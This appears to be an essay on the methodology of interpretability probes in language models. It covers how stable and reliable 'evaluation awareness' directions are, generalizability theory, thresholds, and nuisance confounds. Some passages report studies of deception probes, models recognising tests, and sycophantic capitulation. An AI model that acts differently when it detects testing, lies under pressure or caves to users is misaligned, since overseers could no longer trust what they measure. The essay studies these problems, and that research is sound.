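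A classifier that only counts words can also separate the 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, because those labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions and those labelled as deployment are real user requests. Noël also randomly swapped the labels within the prompt pairs that Manek had released, which gives directions that carry no information about testing. These directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) transplanted prompt formats and found a related problem, that probes for this concept then failed to generalize.

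### How far apart the directions are

Noël also compared the directions with each other, this time in ten models from four families. Directions computed from the same pair of framings, but with different halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. A single task text was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly (0.9925).

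All the framings shared 27.3% of the variance in the directions, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the ordinary text. These shares suggest that individual cosines vary widely around the average of 0.37. Two directions should have a cosine of about 0.67 (0.273 + 0.399) if they share an evaluation text, about 0.59 if they share an ordinary text, and only 0.27 if they share neither. Of the 35 other directions, 5 share a given direction's evaluation text, 5 share its ordinary text and 25 share neither, which gives an average of 0.375, as measured. Two research groups that each write their own evaluation and ordinary texts should therefore expect a cosine of about 0.27 rather than 0.37.

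### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have a theory for scores that depend on how someone chose to measure. Lee Cronbach, who had introduced nomological networks with Meehl, developed generalizability theory with other colleagues in the 1960s and early 1970s. The things that researchers want to compare are the object of measurement, and each choice that could have gone differently is a facet. In an exam, the candidates are the object, and the tasks and the raters are facets. Researchers vary the facets, divide the variance in the scores among them, and calculate the generalizability coefficient

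$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau)+\sigma^2(\delta)} .$$

Here σ²(τ) is the variance in candidates' universe scores, which are the averages they would get over every admissible task and rater. The error variance σ²(δ) covers whatever changes candidates' relative standing, such as a task that suits some better than others.

A worked example in NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from an American council on educational measurement, has three tasks and two raters. The variance between people is 0.25. The error variance is 0.05 from people doing better on some tasks than others, 0.02 from raters favouring some people, and 0.02 from everything left over. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. A task that is hard for everyone doesn't affect this coefficient, because it doesn't change how people rank. It does matter if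 the examiner wants to know each person's level, and for that NCME gives a second, stricter index, which is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

A reliability coefficient also depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. According to *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on measurements such as brain recordings, this "universe of generalization" must always be specified, because reliability is relative to it. For example, an exam that is reliable when the same raters always mark it might be unreliable when anyone could mark it.

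In Noël's study, the models take the place of the candidates, and the framings and scoring items are the facets. Of the variance in scores on the Qwen2.5 models, 0.8% belonged to the model. The coefficient for the usual procedure, with one framing and one sample of items, was 0.018. For k framings and n blocks of items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{M}{M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)} .$$

Here M is the variance between models, F measures how much the differences between models vary across framings, I measures how much those differences vary across items, and R is what remains.

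Adding items reduces only the last two terms. With one framing and an unlimited number of items, the coefficient rises to just 0.021, which means F is about 47 times M. The small table above shows why. The largest model scores highest under the agent framing, but the smallest model scores highest under the private-chat framing. Using 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would make both rankings more precise but wouldn't resolve the contradiction between them.

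Adding framings averages out these disagreements. With an unlimited number of framings and Noël's original sample of items, the coefficient approaches only 0.541, because the error from the items remains at about 0.85 times the variance between models. On these figures, no number of framings would bring the coefficient to the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël's recommendation of about nine framings assumes that models differ as much as the published scores imply. The recommendation fits the OLMo-2 models better, since their own measured variances gave ten.

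Other measurements of AI systems have a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of surrounding software and got a coefficient of 0.251. The models' rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. With so few models, however, the confidence interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the estimate is very uncertain. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio that is close to 1 when a result describes a model paired with an instrument rather than the model itself. The equivalent ratio for Noël's scores, F/(M + F), is about 0.98.

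People's scores depend on the situation too, though usually less. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, raters scored anaesthetists on simulated emergencies, and adding scenarios improved reliability more than adding raters did. Ten scenarios with one rater each would give a reliability coefficient of 0.61, and twenty with two raters would give 0.76. The usual conclusion is that one scenario is a poor measure of anaesthetists' general skill, not that they have none.

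A small coefficient can also mean that the things being measured barely differ, as with Borsboom's equally long rods. Averaged over all 36 pairs of framings, the four Qwen2.5 models' scores lie within 0.023 of one another, whereas the published scores for the same models span 0.102. The models may be almost equally good at representing that someone is testing them. Noël's results are compatible with this, but they show that one framing can't be used to rank the models.

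### Wilam's declared population

Because the verdict depends on the inputs, Wilam describes them in advance and measures how much they matter. The study examines individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on computer code, and its target concepts are elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop. A program wrote the prompts, sampling everything around the target, including names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements, at the rates found in 253,398 Python files. It logged every sampled choice.

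Each target has a set A of prompts that use it in its normal role and a set B in which the same word does something else, such as appear in a comment. A third set, C, contains ordinary code and supplies each neuron's usual mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ at each kind of position. An activation x then becomes z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, and a neuron's entry in the "calibrated concept profile" is

$$\pi = \bar z_A - \bar z_B .$$

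An entry of 2 for the `for` loop means that the neuron's response to the loop exceeds its response to the bare word by twice its usual spread. The model has 147,456 such neurons, and the profile lists one number for each.

Wilam drew sets A and B twice, keeping the same basic code structures but changing their surroundings, and used the distance between the two resulting profiles, √(2(1 − cos)), as the unit of noise. Nine checks then determine whether the profile can be interpreted, and within what limits.

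| Check | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of A and B | The real profile is 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones | Gate |
| Compare two halves of the same set | The real profile is 12.8 times the 95th percentile | Gate |
| Draw the prompts again | Cosine of 0.986 between the two profiles | Restriction |
| Use fewer prompts | 56 of the 720 are enough for a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile | Restriction |
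| Lengthen the prompts | Over 5% of neurons are sensitive to length for eight statements | Restriction |
| Change the mix of surroundings | The profile moves by 2.34 noise units | Restriction |
| Check the error intervals | Too narrow for 33 of 188 targets | Restriction |
| Compare neighbouring statements in A and B | They differ by more than the design allows in all eight targets checked | Restriction |
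| Change the minimum value of σ₀ | The profile moves by 0.004 noise units | Restriction |

Most of the figures are medians over the targets. If either gate had failed, Wilam would have read nothing. A bad result on any other check only narrows what a researcher may claim. This rule is fairly lenient, since the licence still stood, with a warning, even though the prompts broke the design's own limit on neighbouring statements.

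Wilam's check on the mix of surroundings corresponds to the film-review arithmetic. Because the program logged every draw, Wilam could reweight the recorded activations to different proportions without rerunning the model. This moved the profile by more than one noise unit for 184 of the 188 targets. But the unit is small, and the reweighted profiles had a median cosine of 0.91 with the originals, far above the 0.37 between Noël's framings. Wilam changed the proportions of the same surroundings, whereas Noël replaced the text meant to evoke the concept.

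The model also uses the neurons with the largest entries in the profile. For 16 targets, Wilam removed the 5% of neurons with the largest entries and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token where the grammar fixes it. At the end of pretraining, the loss rose by a median of 0.40 nats (about 0.58 bits) more than when Wilam removed random neurons.

Some of these results bear on what the concept is. The top neurons for `for` in a loop overlapped by only about 25% with those for `for` in a comprehension, a compact way to build a list. The overlap expected by chance was 5%, and the overlap between two draws of the loop prompts was 87%. An ordinary linear probe is much less informative. Its median accuracy at separating A from B was at least 99.8% at every trained checkpoint, so an encoding test would have passed nearly every target without showing any difference among them.

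Wilam lists the choices whose effects remain unmeasured. Nobody knows how far the public Python files differ from OpenCoder's training data, which covered 607 programming languages. All the readings come from one position in short prompts. Wilam didn't compare the generated prompts with real code, redraw the prompts with new basic structures, or repeat the study on a second model. Readers can learn from the declaration which population the profile describes, but not whether that was the right population to choose.

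### One concept or thirty-six?

A strict operationalist can accept all of Noël's findings. On this view, each framing defines a different quantity, so Manek measured something different from Chaudhary and colleagues, and their trends don't conflict. The procedures also fail Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, which is that they give the same results wherever anyone has compared them. Noël compared 36 procedures on the same four models, and they did not all rank the models the same way.

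Modest operationalists would report the score for every framing, as Noël also recommends, together with the score of a meaningless direction. These scores would be accurate but not very useful to someone who wants to know whether larger models are better at recognizing tests. Generalizability theory would let operationalists report a single number, because an average over a stated universe of framings is still defined by a procedure. In Jané's looser equation, T = E[X], this means taking the expectation over framings as well as draws. But someone has to specify the universe, and there is no list of all the ways to tell a model that it is being tested.

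Realists have two good replies. First, Noël's conclusion is about an estimator, and a poor estimator doesn't show that the representation is absent. Noël explicitly leaves open whether models represent being evaluated. Second, all the framings share 27.3% of direction variance. If the framings are 36 imperfect attempts to evoke one concept, we would expect a common part, and researchers can isolate it better by averaging. If I extend my arithmetic above to the mean of all 36 directions, the common part would make up about 70% of that mean's squared length.

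However, the common part might be a direction that tracks whether anyone is watching, rather than the concept of being tested. All three ordinary framings in the table include a statement that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange, but much ordinary work is also watched. In Jané's realist equation, this would be part of the bias b, and adding more framings of the same kind would never remove it.

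On the construct-validity reading, disagreement between framings is evidence about the construct. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The choice of instruction pair telling the model to be honest or dishonest explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts in the training statements explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

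Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that each needs its own probe. On questions where the model knew the truth but was under pressure to lie, a generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797 with the best-matched probes. They chose those probes after seeing the results on the same datasets, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. But the instructions often suited the kind of lie, which noise alone wouldn't explain. "Being tested" may likewise cover several things, such as sitting an exam and working under supervision.

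### What would favour either side

Noël gives a small example of how changing the framing can separate two explanations for a high score. Chaudhary and colleagues had left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored suspiciously high, and they cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. A leak doesn't depend on the framing, so it should raise the score under any framing. In Noël's data, the small models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. A leak is still possible, but high scores under one framing are poor evidence for it.

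To check whether a model has the concept of being tested, researchers could extract the common part from five evaluation texts and five ordinary ones, then try it on new texts by other people, using scoring prompts whose format doesn't give away the answer. The results would favour the realist reading if the common part still separated evaluation texts from ordinary ones and ranked the models consistently, and if removing it changed the relevant behaviour under the new framings. The new texts would have to include supervised work that isn't a test, because otherwise the results would fit the concept of being watched equally well.

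The operationalist would have the better case if the common part kept shrinking as the framings became more varied, did no better than a meaningless direction, and had no effect on behaviour. Each framing's own direction might still affect the model under that framing. These results wouldn't prove that the model lacks the concept, but the realist's claim that it has the concept would no longer explain any of them.

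Low cosine similarity between directions can't settle the question on its own. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), directions from two families of methods were almost at right angles but had comparable effects on the models' behaviour.

The results differ across Noël's three series of models. In Qwen2.5, where the model accounts for 0.8% of the variance, they look much as an operationalist would expect. In OLMo-2, the model accounts for 13.1%, the coefficient for a single framing is 0.263, and the score rises with size for five framings in six. The OLMo-2 results give a realist some support, although they come from only four models.

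## How the verdict changes with the threshold

In the film-review case, v had an AUROC of 0.93, and the threshold was 0.90. A threshold turns a graded score into a yes or a no, so it can separate results that barely differ. A direction with an AUROC of 0.901 would pass and one with 0.899 would fail, although the first ranks only 500 more of the 250,000 pairs of reviews correctly. A direction with 0.999 would get the same verdict as the one with 0.901.

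Having a concept may be a matter of degree. If concepts are abilities, as Räz suggests, a model can be better or worse at telling negative reviews from others, and no particular AUROC marks the point where it starts to have the concept. A realist can accept this, just as they can accept that a person's height is a matter of fact even though people need a convention to decide who counts as tall.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tries to grade concepts without a cut-off. At each layer, Henry measures how far apart a model's activations are for two contrasting sets of texts, relative to the spread within each set. The resulting curve often has several peaks, and Henry divides the layers into regions around them. Every region gets a score, from "gentle" to "major", and none is excluded for scoring low. But the program still uses a minimum height for a peak, and lowering it from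 10% to 0.5% of the curve's maximum raised the number of regions in one model from 7 to 10. Henry also warns that the score doesn't track causal importance, so it is still unclear what the grades measure.

### Passing by luck

Any measured AUROC depends partly on which test cases the team happened to draw. Suppose the bar is 0.70 and the standard error is 0.02, which takes roughly 340 examples of the concept and 340 non-examples. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a direction whose true AUROC is A passes with probability

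$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{A - 0.70}{0.02}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True AUROC | Passes one test | Passes two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.69 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 69% | 48% |
| 0.73 | 93% | 87% |

Requiring two passes makes it less likely that a direction below the threshold passes by luck, but a direction whose true AUROC is 0.71, above the threshold, now fails slightly more often than it passes. The same arithmetic applies when a rule requires passing both an encoding test and a use test and the direction has a 69% chance of passing each. If the team instead averages the AUROCs from two separate samples, the direction at 0.71 passes 76% of the time and the one at 0.69 passes 24%.

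Trying several layers has the opposite effect. If the true AUROC is 0.69 at each of three layers and the errors are independent, at least one layer passes 67% of the time. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a narrow pass at the best of thirty layers deserves some suspicion.

Strict operationalists, who allow for no error in a score, have no use for this table, but modest operationalists and realists do.

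### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts capitulation, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They set a "usability bar" of 0.70 without deriving it. The results for the two models, 0.582 and 0.548, were well below it. They planned to run ablations only if a direction passed, so they never tested whether these weak directions affected behaviour.

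*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, their November 2026 follow-up, covers eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected in one of four ways (plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, or an appeal to what others think), and the model answered again. The researchers counted a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one as a flip.

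To find the direction, they used the questions on which a model had flipped under some objections and held firm under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before holding firm from the average before flipping, then averaged these differences across questions. They scored each question on a direction found from the other questions. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

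Three models passed: Qwen 7B (0.778), Qwen 14B (0.720) and Llama 8B (0.710). The researchers conclude that a usable direction emerges somewhere between 3 and 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their published AUROCs give quite different conclusions with other bars:

| Bar, in addition to the shuffled-label condition | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| None | All except Qwen 0.5B |
| 0.60 | Qwen 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3B and 8B |
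| 0.65 | Qwen 7B and 14B; Llama 3B and 8B |
| 0.70 | Qwen 7B and 14B; Llama 8B |
| 0.75 | Qwen 7B |

The researchers point out that the sudden change comes from crossing a fixed threshold. In Llama, the AUROC itself climbs gradually, from 0.569 to 0.655 to 0.710.

They then ablated the direction in three models and counted flips on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in points | 95% interval |
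|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 (pass) | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 (pass) | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction that scored well above the threshold had a detectable effect. The direction in Qwen 1.5B had outperformed its shuffled-label control, so a team that required only statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery. The researchers take this as a sign that probe quality predicts causal relevance and significance doesn't, but they caution against generalising a specific number from three models.

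That caution is right, and the evidence is weaker than the ordering suggests. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes −4.8, so ablating its direction may have as large an effect as in Qwen 7B. The interval for Llama 8B excludes an effect of that size, but Llama belongs to another family, and 13% of its answers degenerated into repetition both with and without the ablation. Even if AUROC had no bearing on the effect, the probe with the highest AUROC of the three would have the largest effect one time in three. A fourth case would help. The plan required an ablation in Qwen 14B once that model had passed, but the researchers, who predict it will have no effect, postponed it to save money.

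### An enrichment of 1.7 or of 20

The threshold can also change the size of a headline figure. Henry reports a companion study of 28 models that tested whether gentle regions are causally active. It removed a concept's direction at one layer and measured how much the separation between the two sets of texts fell. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, 98% of gentle regions counted as active, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak, so gentle regions were 3.5 times as likely to pass. The ratio is about 1.7 with a threshold of 5 points and about 20 with a threshold of 50 points.

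All three ratios describe the same measurements. Since 98% of gentle regions pass at 20 points, at least 98% pass at 5, so the ratio of 1.7 there means that nearly 60% of the distant layers pass too. At 50 points, no more than 5% of the distant layers can pass, which is largely why the ratio is so much higher. Henry is right to give the range, because reporting only the 50-point ratio could impress readers and reporting only the 5-point ratio could support a sceptic.

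Henry also warns that the comparison is partly circular. The regions surround layers where separation is high, and the comparison layers lie where it is low, so removing the direction should reduce separation more in the regions in any case. The ablation also deletes the difference between averages that defines separation, which guarantees a drop at the ablated layer. Only the part of the drop that carries through to the final layer is informative. A higher threshold makes the ratio more striking but removes neither problem. A small test on the models' next-token predictions avoided the circularity, and it found that ablation at the peaks did no better than ablation at matched control layers.

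### What declaring a bar in advance prevents

If a team picks a bar of 0.70 after seeing an AUROC of 0.71, the pass is uninformative. The same problem arises when researchers choose the cut-off for classifying single cases after seeing the results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that a direction for being tested classifies 120 prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.767, using the cut-off that worked best on those same prompts. The paper presents this figure as descriptive, and accuracy on new prompts would probably be lower.

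A threshold set in advance can still be a poor one. Aamir and Bin Adil also searched for capitulation in individual attention heads, small components within each layer. A head had to beat a limit corrected for the number of heads searched and exceed its own shuffled-label average by two standard deviations. In Qwen 7B, twelve heads beat the corrected limit of 0.821, and the best reached 0.840. The model still failed, because the second requirement set that head's threshold at 0.924. Qwen 3B passed by 0.006 with heads that the researchers regard as noise. They found that the shuffled scores included too many extreme values for a standard deviation to describe them well. They kept the registered verdicts as their main result and reported the alternative alongside them.

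Varying a threshold can show that its exact value hardly affects the verdict. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) required a minimum share of the attainable score to remain after the controls. None of 2,304 results passed, whether the minimum was 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The other conditions for a pass stayed the same, so the comparison rules out only the choice of this threshold as the cause of the failures.

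### Grounds for a bar

A threshold can be based on a null distribution, the range of scores that the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. How impressive an AUROC is depends on that range. In the study with the 120 prompts, random directions had an average AUROC of 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102. A threshold two standard deviations above that average would be 0.68, which 0.70 barely exceeds. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, so 0.70 is far more impressive there.

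The verdict also depends on what researchers count as "nothing to find." In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the effect with those of three sets of 320 control directions. None of the random directions had as large an effect, nor did any direction drawn from the activations' eight main dimensions. For the third set, they rebuilt the direction after randomly swapping the two sides of the prompt pairs, and four of the resulting directions had larger effects than the original. The original therefore passed two comparisons at the 0.01 level and failed the third. But all four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the original, so the third comparison was harder partly because some of the controls were close copies of the direction being tested.

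The set of controls must also be large enough. A direction that beats all B controls has a p-value of 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept direction with ten random ones, so the p-value for a single concept in a single model could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, which is too high to meet a 0.05 threshold.

A threshold based on intuition about chance can also be too low. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) planned to count a success when a probe got both of two matched cases right, and assumed that guessing would produce a success 25% of the time. But the two cases had opposite answers, so a probe that knows nothing and always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time. In simulations, the 25% threshold was passed every time. Sion replaced the rule before recording the activations.

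Even a well-made null distribution shows only that a result is better than chance. With enough data, an AUROC of 0.51 will clear it.

Another approach is to set the threshold relative to other neurons' scores. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used a program that matches each neuron in an image model with a word and scores the match. Earlier work had suggested a fixed cut-off of 0.16, but Dorszewski and colleagues used each layer's average score because scores depend on the words and images in the test. This makes layers easier to compare, but a neuron can fall below the cut-off merely because other neurons in its layer match their words better. It also guarantees that some neurons in every layer will pass, however poor the matches are.

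A threshold based on behaviour would be more informative. Researchers could ablate many directions with different AUROCs and find the level at which ablation starts to change the model's behaviour. They would also have to ablate directions that fail the test, since a team that ablates only directions above 0.70 can't learn whether 0.65 would have been enough. Three cases are too few to locate such a level, and it might differ between concepts or families of models.

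The cost of errors gives yet another ground. Suppose a direction is useful if its true AUROC is at least 0.70, and trusting a useless direction costs nine times as much as discarding a useful one. The team should then pass a direction only if

$$P(\text{useful}) \ge \frac{c_{\text{false pass}}}{c_{\text{false pass}} + c_{\text{false fail}}} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9 .$$

With a standard error of 0.02 and no prior reason to favor any AUROC value, this requires a measured AUROC of about 0.726. If discarding a useful direction is instead nine times as bad as relying on a poor one, 0.674 is enough. A measured 0.71 fails the first requirement and meets the second, although the evidence about the model is the same. Realists can accept both verdicts as decisions about whether to rely on the direction, but they can't accept both as answers to whether the model has the concept.

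### What a failed test shows

A direction can fail because the model lacks the concept or because the test couldn't detect it. Suppose that before the test the model is equally likely to have the concept or lack it, and that the test wrongly passes 5% of the time when the concept is absent. If the test passes 95% of the time when the concept is present, a fail lowers the probability that the model has the concept from 50% to 5%. If it passes only 20% of the time when the concept is present, a fail lowers that probability only to 46%.

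*Before the Choice* shows how a test can turn out to be insensitive. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small networks of paths and chose one of two opening moves. Sion tested whether its activations just before the answer carried information about the path it didn't choose. To meet the criterion, a probe had to identify a state on that path more accurately than four baselines on sealed data, which Sion evaluated once. The probe was right on both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. Sion recorded the criterion as not met but declined to infer that the information was absent.

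Later checks supported that decision. The probe couldn't reliably identify even states named outright in the prompt, so it would probably have failed whatever the model represented. Sion redesigned the test and required the new probe to pass a positive control, a task where the answer is known to be available. The probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path with 80% accuracy. It reached only 39.9%, so Sion classed the whole result as inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, accuracy rose to 88.6%, and the probe also correctly identified the rest of the chosen path 75.6% of the time.

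Accuracy for the path not chosen was then 52.1% (interval 48.0% to 55.7%), where chance is 50%. This negative result is more informative than the original one because the probe had already decoded similar information, but it applies only to that probe and that arrangement of the prompt. When the rules came in a different order, accuracy rose to 70.3%, although the activations for the candidate answers may have helped in that arrangement.

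Aamir and Bin Adil draw a stronger conclusion from their failures, which they call measured absences. Their positive control was a direction for whether the user had objected at all, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. This shows that the procedure worked, but an objection in the prompt is much easier to detect than a coming change of answer, which the same procedure may still miss. Most of the failing directions also did better than their shuffled-label controls, so the failures show at most that no direction reached the declared level.

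Luo and colleagues recommend that, before drawing a negative conclusion, researchers plant directions with a known resemblance to the target and measure how strong the resemblance must be for the test to detect it. A team claiming absence should also name the smallest AUROC that would matter and show that all plausible values lie below it. The capitulation study gives no intervals for its AUROCs, but the spread of the shuffled scores suggests a standard error of about 0.05 for Llama 3B. That model's direction failed with an AUROC of 0.655, so a true value above 0.70 would not be surprising.

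## When a direction tracks something that only goes along with the concept

A direction can clear any threshold and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose T is 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it criticises it, and N is 1 or 0 in the same way for the food. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein compares a score equal to T with a score equal to T plus some fraction of N. If the fraction is one half, the four possible cases are:

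| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised | Criticised | 0 | 0 |
| Criticised | Praised | 0 | 0.5 |
| Praised | Criticised | 1 | 1 |
| Praised | Praised | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. A cut-off of 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly with either score. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the first score stays the same and the second changes by 0.5.

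The difference matters to anyone who uses the score for more than sorting. Suppose half of a restaurant's reviews praise the service throughout the year, while a new cook raises the share that praise the food from 40% to 80%. The average of the first score stays at 0.5, but the average of the second rises from 0.7 to 0.9. An owner who uses the second score to measure service would wrongly conclude that the service had improved.

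### How far the nuisance moves the score

To find out how much this happens in practice, Klein studied four pairs of target and nuisance in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein found 70 directions by ordinary methods, ten at each of seven layers: one difference of averages, five logistic regressions with different settings, and four versions of partial least squares, another way of fitting a weighted sum. In the main condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts, so nine in ten restaurant reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

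Klein then edited texts so that only the nuisance changed, and measured

$$\text{nuisance sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average gap in score between } T=1 \text{ and } T=0} .$$

For T + 0.5N this is 0.5. Crowd workers wrote the restaurant edits. A language model made the others, for example by swapping pronouns and first names in biographies, or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models, including the one that made those edits, judged each pair of texts without being told which text was edited or what was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged the target unchanged. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

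The table gives the sensitivity of directions whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity in Qwen | Sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
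| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In Qwen, rewriting the food sentence moved some "service" scores most of the way from one class to the other. On reviews that praised one thing and criticised the other, the most accurate directions had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69. The restaurant figures come from only 86 accepted edits and nine equivalent directions in Qwen. Filtering the edits doesn't seem to have created the effect, because the shifts were even larger when Klein used all 210.

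A direction with a higher AUROC isn't necessarily cleaner either. Among the competitive directions, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma to +0.38 for biographies in the same model. More accurate directions therefore tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance for the reviews, but more sensitive for the biographies. Editing the target doesn't help to choose between directions, because every leading direction responded strongly to a rewritten service sentence, whether or not it also responded to the food.

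Klein ran a further test on toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the feature that only goes along with toxicity. The judges rejected most of the edits, but the unedited comments were enough to show a problem, because the most accurate "toxicity" directions tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke got a similar result with images in *Probing the Probes* (2025). They trained a probe for horses on an image model and collected 50 horse-free pictures that it classified as containing horses. They then trained a second probe to separate those pictures from other horse-free ones. Across 148 concepts, these second probes detected the actual concept with an average accuracy of 74%, even though none of their training pictures contained it. Ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing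 would give 50%. Some of the misclassified horse-free pictures may have shown other animals with legs and manes, which are part of our idea of a horse, so background scenery may not account for all of the 74%.

### What better training data and erasure repair

The two product-review pairs help identify the cause. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When Klein gave both features the same artificial correlation with sentiment in the training data, the directions depended on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. So the dependence came mainly from the data used to find the direction, and we may learn little about the model from it.

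When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and the product reviews. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. Individual restaurant scores still typically moved by a quarter of the gap, but these large shifts went in opposite directions, so the average could be near zero.

The remaining sensitivity has a geometric source. Let **u** be the direction in which activations move when the service changes from bad to good, and **n** the direction in which they move when the food does, both of length 1. If a team uses **u** as its score, an edit to the food changes the score by

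$$(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{n})\cdot\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{u} ,$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them. For the restaurant reviews, Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Balanced training data can't remove that overlap, because it lies in the activations. In a simulation with balanced data, increasing the overlap raised nuisance sensitivity by more than 0.8 while the AUROC of the ordinary methods changed by at most 0.03. Logistic regression on the real reviews inherited much less of the overlap than the difference of averages did.

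Another remedy is to erase the nuisance by removing the component along **n** from every activation before training the probe. With the correlated training data, this reduced the sensitivity of a logistic probe in Qwen from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.83 to 0.34 for food, and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. The remaining sensitivity for food, about a third of the gap, is still large.

A team can also choose among its directions by checking their AUROC on cases where target and nuisance disagree. This usually lowered the sensitivity where it had been high. But a direction can pass this check and still respond to the nuisance. In the table of four cases, T + 0.5N gives 1 when only the service is good and 0.5 when only the food is, so it passes perfectly. Comparing reviews that share an opinion of the service but differ on the food would show that the direction also responds to the food.

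All these repairs need labels for the nuisance and some texts in which its label differs from the target's. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, point out that nobody can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of exceptions are enough. In practice, their probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation in the training data passed 0.5. Klein's 90% agreement amounts to a correlation of 0.8. At 70% agreement, a correlation of 0.4, the shifts for gender and for the two product-review nuisances were small, but those for food in Qwen still ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore not a safe limit for every concept.

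### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls part of a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role in those tasks as a concept would in a person's thinking, but fails to do so in some task outside the set. Boge compares it to a person who votes on behalf of an absent colleague and fills the colleague's role only at that meeting.

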